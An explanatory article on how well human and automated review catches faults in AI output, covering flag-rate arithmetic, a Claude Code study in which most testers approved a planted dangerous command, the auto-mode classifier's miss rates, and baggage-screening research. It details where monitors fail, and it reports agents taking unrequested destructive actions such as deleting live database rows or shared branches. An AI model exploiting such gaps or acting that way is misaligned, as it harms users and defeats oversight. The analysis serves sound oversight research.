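# Human review of AI-generated content before release: what reviewers' flag rates show, and what a flag rate of zero means

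## What a review gate does and what its flag rate is made of

Many organisations now let AI systems draft text, software, medical notes and advertisements, and require a person to approve each draft before anyone uses it. This step is a review gate. The reviewer either passes an item or flags it, which means rejecting it, correcting it or escalating it to someone else. The flag rate is the share of reviewed items that the reviewer flags, rightly or wrongly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight more broadly, as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operations or effects. At a review gate, the person uses that authority on one item at a time, before release.

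Flag rates are easy to collect, since approval software can log every decision, but they are much harder to interpret. If a reviewer flags 3% of drafts one month and none the next, the AI system may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the drafts.

One example of a review gate is at Anoki, a company that turns online shop listings into 15-second video ads. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes the errors the gate has to stop, such as trousers with a pocket the real pair lacks, luggage with a misplaced wheel, or narration that calls a suitcase unbreakable when the shop's listing does not. The reviewer watches the whole ad and answers six questions, on the product, scene quality, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. Fixed rules then turn the answers into a verdict of approve, edit or reject, and both edit and reject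 count as flags. In a round of 120 ads, the majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 60% of the scenes. One such scene is enough to reject an ad, so the same marks would have rejected 117 of the 120 ads. The flag rate was therefore 60% counted by scene and 97.5% counted by ad, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which was counted.

### Three designs for the gate

The most obvious design has a person look at every item. The reviewer can still miss problems, and may miss more as a session goes on. At Anoki, one reviewer checked 60 ads with the findings of the company's AI checkers hidden. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The later ads were probably no better than the earlier ones, because the same reviewer had marked the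 same ads two weeks before, with the AI findings on screen, and those marks showed no steady decline. This evidence comes from an exploratory analysis of one person's reviews.

Full review also needs enough hours. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) states that the number of items times the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewer time available. Ten thousand drafts at three minutes each take 500 hours. With fewer hours, reviewers leave some drafts unread or read all of them less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut examiners' time per application led them to search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity.

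When there are too many drafts to read, reviewers often check a random sample. If a person checks 500 of 10,000 drafts, the flag rate in the sample estimates the share that person would flag in all of them. But the check catches few of the defective drafts. If 2% are defective, the sample holds about ten of the 200 bad ones, and the other 190 go out unread. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* adds that reviewers usually sample decisions that have already taken effect, so the harm may come before the check. It also warns that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, especially where a system performs badly for one group of people.

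The remaining design sends people only the items that an automated check has flagged, which reduces the number they have to review. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on cleaning databases compiled from scientific papers, proposes ranking records by how suspicious they look, so that people can audit a few hundred records instead of ten thousand, which would be impossible. But no person sees an error the check has missed. Some errors cannot be caught by any check of this kind: *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI screening for the US food-assistance programme, notes that software reading a case file cannot flag income from a job the applicant never disclosed. A check can also miss errors that are visible in the material. Anoki's reviewers found a script problem in 88 reviews. If the company had asked about the script only where its AI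 checker had raised something, reviewers would not have been asked about it in 60 of those 88.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a starker case, from a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. The automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human review of the same set confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model that graded the conversations often noted a suspected bug, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks, so these notes raised no alerts. The result of 0 of 23 can't be taken as typical, because it comes from one product and a test set heavy in the kinds of conversation the gate handles worst. Still, a reviewer who relied on that gate's alerts would have reviewed none of the conversations. People may also take a lack of alerts as a good sign. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating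 AI in clinical decisions, describes a tendency to treat it as active reassurance.

In this design, the success rates of the two stages multiply. The food-assistance simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that reach them. If the automated check singles out 70% of errors, the two stages together stop 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all errors.

### Four outcomes and one formula

Under any of these designs, each item that reaches a reviewer is either defective or sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. There are four possible outcomes: a caught error (defective and flagged), a false flag (sound but flagged), an escaped error (defective but passed) and a correct pass (sound and passed). Escaped errors and correct passes look the same in the approval log. Naito makes the same point about institutions generally, which observe and respond to only the errors that someone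 detects, while undetected errors accumulate with volume.

Three quantities determine how many items fall under each outcome. The defect rate is the share of arriving items that contain an error the gate exists to stop. The catch rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags, and the false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Together they give the flag rate:

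**flag rate = defect rate × catch rate + (1 − defect rate) × false-flag rate**

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for AI systems that grade other systems' answers, using the law of total probability. They also rearrange it to recover the defect rate as (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula requires both the catch rate and the false-flag rate, and most organisations have measured neither.

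Suppose 10,000 drafts arrive and 2% of them, 200 drafts, are defective. Two reviewers each go through the whole pile.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-flag rate | 1% | 2.2% |
| Caught errors | 160 | 40 |
| False flags | 98 | about 216 |
| **Total flags** | **258** | **about 256** |
| Escaped errors | 40 | 160 |
| Correct passes | 9,702 | about 9,584 |

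A and B both show a flag rate of about 2.6% on a dashboard, but B lets through four times as many errors. The backward calculation doesn't help a manager who wrongly assumes that B works as A does. It gives a defect rate of 1.97%, almost exactly the true figure, so the manager concludes that B is catching four errors in five.

When defects are rare, the flag rate depends mainly on how reviewers treat sound items, so A and B can easily have the same flag rate despite very different catch rates. At a defect rate of 2%, one percentage point on the catch rate moves the flag rate by 0.02 points, while one point on the false-flag rate moves it by 0.98, or 49 times as much. B's catch rate is 60 points lower than A's, but a false-flag rate about 1.2 points higher is enough to make up the difference. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports the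 same effect where AI systems label prohibited content: when violations are rare, most of the error in the measured total comes from the false-positive rate.

Real figures are just as ambiguous. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If each departure from a recommendation counts as a flag, the flag rate is 5%. The officers may have had good reason to trust the tool, or they may have stopped forming their own judgments.

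Re-reading the flagged items helps a little. A second reader would soon notice that only 16% of B's flags are real errors, compared with 62% of A's. But a reviewer who flags very little and is always right would pass that check no matter how many errors they missed. To count missed errors, someone has to examine the items the reviewer didn't flag, or estimate the catch rate by planting known errors in the queue.

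### Sensitivity and threshold

A and B differ in skill. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people pick out signals from noise, can be used to measure skill separately from willingness to flag. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. In this theory, every draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Defective drafts arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap because some sound drafts look odd and some defective ones read well. The reviewer flags any draft that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the threshold, which describes how readily the reviewer flags. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups and describes how well the reviewer tells good drafts from bad.

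If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for sound and defective drafts, both quantities can be calculated from the table. A flags 1% of sound drafts, so A's threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average sound draft. A also flags 80% of defective drafts, so the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the average defective draft. The two averages are therefore 2.33 + 0.84 = 3.17 standard deviations apart. B's threshold is 2.01 standard deviations above the average sound draft and 0.84 above the average defective draft, so B's averages are only 2.01 − 0.84 = 1.17 apart.

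Telling B to flag more would therefore be poor advice, because B already flags sound drafts more readily than A does. To catch 160 errors by lowering the threshold alone, B would have to flag about 37% of the sound drafts, or some 3,600. B needs better sensitivity, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what tends to damage it: badly designed interfaces, too little time with each item, and insufficient attention, motivation and training.

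Changing the threshold for flagging raises or lowers the catch rate and the false-flag rate together. Better sensitivity at the same flag rate raises the catch rate and lowers the false-flag rate. Anoki's product checker, an AI model that compares each scene with the catalogue photos, shows the effect of the threshold. At the company's setting, it catches nearly all defects, and about half of its alerts are right. At a stricter setting, 71% of its alerts would be right, but it would catch only 15 of 29 defective scenes.

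### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a draft is defective, given everything the reviewer can see. Flagging the draft is a mistake if it is sound, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × the false-flag cost. Passing it is a mistake if it is defective, so the expected cost of passing is p × the escaped-error cost. Flagging is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

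**flag when p > false-flag cost ÷ (false-flag cost + escaped-error cost)**

If a false flag costs 1 and an escaped error costs 19, the reviewer should flag a draft when its chance of being defective is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At a 10% chance, flagging costs 0.9 on average and passing costs 1.9, so the reviewer should flag the draft even though it has a 90% chance of being fine. At a 3% chance, flagging costs 0.97 and passing costs 0.57, so the reviewer should pass it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which also allows for costs that come with correct decisions. It also gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

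If a false flag is weighted 1 and a missed error 19, and the bell curves stay the same, reviewer A's best threshold under this rule catches about 90% of errors and falsely flags about 3% of sound drafts. A would then flag roughly 470 drafts, most of them sound, instead of 258. The weighted total of mistakes would still fall from 858 to about 670, because 20 fewer errors would escape.

In practice, it is hard to know how much harm a false alarm does and how much a missed defect does. At Anoki, a reviewer can dismiss a false alert from the AI checker with one click, while a missed defect can reach customers. But the harm from each false alarm may grow as they accumulate. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a ward nurse who has received so many false sepsis alerts, dozens over several weeks, that she dismisses them by reflex. Authors and engineers who receive a reviewer's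 false flags could well start to do the same, and then each false flag also reduces the attention they give to the next real error.

### Automation bias and the unknown quantities

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of it, the use of automated output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

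Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of the 40 test cases, so these percentages do not apply directly to a working clinic.

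Too much trust in the system that wrote the draft lowers a review gate's catch rate, but too much trust in an AI checker can raise its flag rate. The Anoki reviewer who judged the same 60 ads twice marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with the checker's findings on screen and in 19% without them. The ads were identical, so the defect rate was the same both times. Either the findings helped the reviewer see real defects, or the reviewer accepted false findings, or both. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust, because nobody had independently labelled those scenes.

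At most gates, no item is reviewed twice, so the defect rate is uncertain too. Suppose reviewer A's total falls from 258 flags to about 179. The AI system may have improved, so that only 1% of drafts are defective and 20 errors escape. Or A may be tired and catching 40% of errors instead of 80%, so that 120 escape. Or the organisation may have clarified a rule that A had been misreading, which cuts the false-flag rate to 0.2% and leaves the escaped errors at 40, as before. All three changes produce the same drop, give or take a flag, so the flag rate alone is not enough to tell whether the defect rate, the catch rate or the false-flag rate has changed.

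## Coding agents: users approve 97% of prompts and miss most planted dangers

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task, and Anthropic's AI model, Claude, carries it out by reading files, editing them and running commands on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the tool in Manual mode prompts the developer for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. At each prompt the developer reviews a single action, and denying it counts as a flag.

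Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The flag rate fell from 7% to 3%, and neither post explains why. Claude may have proposed fewer actions that users objected to, users may have read less, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

These rates cover only the prompts that people saw, and many developers have set Claude Code to skip some of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and some of these rules allow any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Denials as a share of everything Claude ran were therefore below 3%.

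### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude can also ask the user to approve a plan. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for commands, and Anthropic cites the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They probably do, but plans and commands also differ in ways that would make the rejection rates differ even if users read both with equal care.

A developer may reject a plan that contains no mistake because they want a different design. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some described planning with an agent as a negotiation. One would ask why the agent thought it needed two classes, or why it had laid out the folders a certain way. Agents also misread goals when the instructions leave gaps, so a first plan often needs correcting. Plans have a higher defect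 rate than commands, most of which are routine and safe, and developers also judge plans on preference.

Rejecting a plan also takes less work than finding the problem later, because the developer has to read each new version of the code. Developers see a plan while they are still thinking about what they want, whereas permission prompts appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work.

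The developers in these interviews rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to, because they had already split the work into small pieces that were easy to check afterwards. If so, they paid little attention to individual commands partly because they had planned the work carefully. That is reasonable as long as the agent keeps to the plan, but several developers assumed that it had without checking. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did, so the interviews can suggest reasons but can't establish how common they are.

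Nobody has planted bad plans to see whether users notice them. A user who rejects 39% of plans, mostly over design preferences, could still approve one with a serious fault.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic did plant errors in a study of command approvals. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

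The testers denied the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The sampling error is only about two percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop compares different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is the more obvious explanation, and the rarity of anything worth stopping may also contribute, an effect researchers have studied closely in airport baggage screening.

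Because each tester saw only one planted command, Anthropic also can't tell whether one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or whether everyone read about one prompt in seven. The difference matters to an employer, because the remedy for the first is to choose or train reviewers differently, and the remedy for the second is to show everybody fewer prompts. Several planted commands per person would have helped to distinguish the two.

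### Why the approval rate could not show this

Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts in ordinary use concerns a dangerous command. Among 10,000 prompts, ten would be dangerous, and users with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop one or two of them. If users approve 97% of all prompts, they deny 300, and nearly all of those denials concern commands that were not dangerous. The true share of dangerous commands is unknown, but any small share gives a similar result.

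If the same users caught all ten and treated the other commands as before, they would deny about 309 prompts instead of 300, and the approval rate would fall from 97% to 96.9%. A dashboard that rounds to whole numbers would still show 97%. The researchers could detect the misses with the planted command because they knew in advance which item was dangerous and how many people had seen one.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are clicking by reflex. In the example above, a user who read every prompt and denied only the dangerous ones would have approved 99.9%. Anthropic's August post argues that a rate as high as 97% suggests many users are clicking by reflex. That may well be right, but the better evidence is the 910 testers who approved a command they should have stopped.

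### The automated check on the same commands

Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews Claude's actions in the user's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers denied 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

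| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester denied** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed may also have looked less alarming to people.

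An 89% catch rate isn't enough to judge a classifier without a false-flag rate, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%. The August post gives no false-flag rate for the study. It does report that at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a classifier denial, and it cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. But the 10% figure is also a flag rate, so readers can't tell from it whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

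### What the second stage gained and lost

The March post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports both kinds of error for an earlier, two-stage version of the classifier. First, a fast filter made a yes-or-no decision on each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the same material again and reasoned through it before deciding.

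| | Fast filter alone | With the reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|
| False flags on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage checks only the actions that the fast filter has flagged. It can withdraw flags but not add them, so it can reduce false flags only at the risk of more misses. On these figures, it withdrew about 95% of the false flags and about 11% of the correct flags on the 52 real cases. It distinguished the two well, but the number of dangerous actions the system missed still rose from three or four of the 52 to roughly nine.

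Whether the reasoning stage is worth using depends on how rare dangerous actions are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the stage prevents about 800 false blocks for each extra danger it lets through, so removing it would help only if one missed danger did more harm than that many false blocks. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, the figure drops to about 80. A false block does little harm here because Claude receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a person had to settle each false block, the fast filter alone would bring back hundreds of prompts for every 10,000 actions.

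The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any danger that nobody noticed.

Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for developers who had been skipping the prompts altogether, but "arguably a regression" for those who approve each action carefully. In its August post, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the changes affect important production systems.

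### How far the tester study applies to real work

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. It also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. In the same post, it reports that auto mode users at business customers that had adopted the feature shipped about 25% more code changes. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims.

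The most serious problem is that the testers risked nothing by approving a dangerous command. They were working in a test environment, so a command to wipe out a company's database had no such database to destroy. If a reviewer's threshold should depend on the harm a missed error would do, approving the command might even have been sensible, because that harm was close to zero. Developers protecting their own projects would probably catch more.

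By contrast, other features of the study may have made the dangers easier to catch. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were plainly dangerous. Real mistakes can be harder to spot. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user might only have meant those on their own machine. Such a command looks like what the user asked for. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people can approve obvious dangers at a very high rate, but it's a poor estimate of how much a particular engineering team would miss.

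Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded the harm in each session. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Unlike the testers, these users had something to lose, so the comparison is a useful supplement to the tester study. But they had chosen their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages also don't give the rate of harm across all use.

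### Why people stop checking

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people have to approve one action after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute part of the problem to users having to supervise a coding agent while doing their own work. To judge a prompt properly, users have to remember the agent's plan and what it has already done, then work out what the next step could damage. When nearly every answer is yes, they fall back on quick, automatic judgments. The paper is a position paper and draws on earlier research for these claims.

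Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, and these users gave more ordinary reasons. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task didn't matter much, or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some had decided to stop checking, while others realised they had stopped only when something went wrong. One user started paying attention again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

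Some developers who approve fewer actions may be supervising the agent in a different way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's steps to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This could be a sensible use of their time if they can tell when something has gone wrong.

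Dissanayake and colleagues tested that condition in a separate experiment, asking 36 people to complete short Python tasks with an agent that sometimes made a mistake. Some mistakes made the automatic tests fail, which gave participants a clear warning. In 71 tasks, the code was wrong but passed the tests. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of these (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

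These participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 tasks, a participant's checks produced evidence that could have revealed the mistake, but in five of those the participant didn't recognise it. So even a complete log of the checks would have made the review look more effective than it was.

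A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the mistake. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% may not be typical of programmers in general.

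### When the volume of code doubles

Developers can review AI-written code after it is finished, as well as approving commands one at a time. They usually submit the finished code as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

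The usual quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. A manager watching these two numbers would have concluded that reviewers were keeping up with twice the output.

The number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

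He and colleagues warn that the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once approval has become more lenient or automatic. They give more weight to reverts and later bug fixes, which should rise if more defects get through, and they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. This is somewhat reassuring, but developers revert code only after someone notices a problem. Slow-growing faults and poor maintainability could take longer to appear than the study lasted. The study also covers only one company, which has unusually generous AI budgets.

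Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny than other code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. In a different sample, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024. Code without traceable AI use still got a formal human review about 80% of the time, but comments on it fell to the same level as comments on AI-assisted code. Developers may have had less to object to, or they may have been reading everything less closely. A company could find out which by having someone reread a sample of the changes approved without comment, without knowing the original verdict.

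## Airport baggage screening: why rare faults are missed and how screeners are tested

Airport screeners also pass or stop one item at a time. They look at an X-ray image of each bag for a few seconds, and almost every bag is harmless. Psychologists have used the job as a model to study the more general question of whether people miss things more often simply because those things are rare.

In an experiment reported in *Nature* in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for a tool among overlapping, see-through photographs of other objects, a rough imitation of a packed bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) cites these figures and reports a similar rise in its own experiment. When Wolfe's group repeated the test with realistic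 X-ray images of bags, misses rose from 20% when half the bags held a target to 46% when 2% did. Researchers call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

Because of this effect, the catch rate at a review gate depends partly on the defect rate. If an AI system improves until errors are rare, its reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, so a catch rate measured in the system's early months will overstate the current rate. The improvement is still worth having because fewer errors get through in total. At the 2005 miss rates, volunteers looking at 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare.

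### Why rare items get past people

Wolfe's group has proposed two explanations, which can both be true. People may need more evidence before they answer "present", which means they have a higher threshold for flagging. They may also stop looking sooner, because after many empty images in a row a quick "absent" is nearly always right.

Both changes reduce catches and can reduce false flags, so error counts alone cannot distinguish them. Response times help because the time a person takes to answer "absent" shows how long they searched before stopping. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) tested searches in which a target was present as often as 98% of the time. At that frequency, people missed very few targets and raised many more false alarms, as would be expected with a looser threshold. They also took much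 longer to answer "absent", while their times for "present" hardly changed. A looser threshold alone would not easily explain the longer searches, so Wolfe and Van Wert argued that target frequency affects two separate decisions.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of shorter searches. People look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage-screening research. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that many misses occur because the person never looked at the target. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at neither made searches more thorough nor reduced the low-prevalence effect.

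Other misses happen because the searcher presses the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to search images for tools and gave half of them an extra key that reversed their previous answer. Without the extra key, people missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one and 31% when only 2% did. With it, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a group. Participants had noticed many of the tools but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

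This matters more when the work is fast. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and are less likely to answer before they have thought. A permission prompt that a developer answers with one key, dozens of times a day, is closer to the fast task. A short delay in which the developer can take back an approval would be an easy precaution, though it would not help anyone who never read the command.

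*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the most complete summary of these experiments, is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change consistently. The true shift in thresholds may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But the direction of the shift was very consistent, and the analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

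### Trained screeners

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested officers who had just finished training. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of X-rays for guns, knives and bombs, which were scarce in every set except the fourth. The officers were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were scarce again. Tiredness can't explain a gain so late in the session, but practice might explain part of it.

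In a hospital study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a screening service's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers during ordinary work than in the special session. The session also differed from a normal working day in other ways, so frequency may not account for the whole gap.

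People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, looked for 78 illegal items. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that they spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. But a reviewer who sees misspelt names every day and an invented medical claim once a year could easily become good at catching only the misspellings. An overall catch rate would hide this, because nearly all the errors would be misspellings.

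### Threat Image Projection

Real weapons turn up so rarely that an airport could wait a very long time to find out whether a particular screener would notice one. Many countries therefore require airports to use Threat Image Projection, software that adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' real bags during normal screening. If the screener reports the weapon, the software immediately shows a message that it was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that the system records screeners' responses and that airports use them to measure performance. An airport can calculate each screener's catch rate from these records. According to Becker and colleagues, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard has to take remedial training.

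Planted threats may also improve screening, since they make threats less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 images that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of images with a T to 25%. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no increase in false alarms.

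The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When the researchers planted only one of these letters, detection of the other did not improve. In a later experiment, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the less common one rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often, which may explain the difference.

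If reviewers respond the same way, planting wrong prices would help them find wrong prices but might not help them find invented quotations. But letters are a simple case, and Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might prompt people to look for weapons in general, though nobody has yet shown this.

Other results also give reason for caution about using planted items as a remedy. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

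### What a good score on planted threats leaves out

A high score on projected images is evidence that screeners can detect the kinds of weapon in the image library, but a new kind of bomb may look like none of them. If the stored images look pasted on, screeners may also learn to recognise the pasting. The score also leaves out false flags, which Evans and colleagues could measure because they inserted cancer-free cases as well as cancers.

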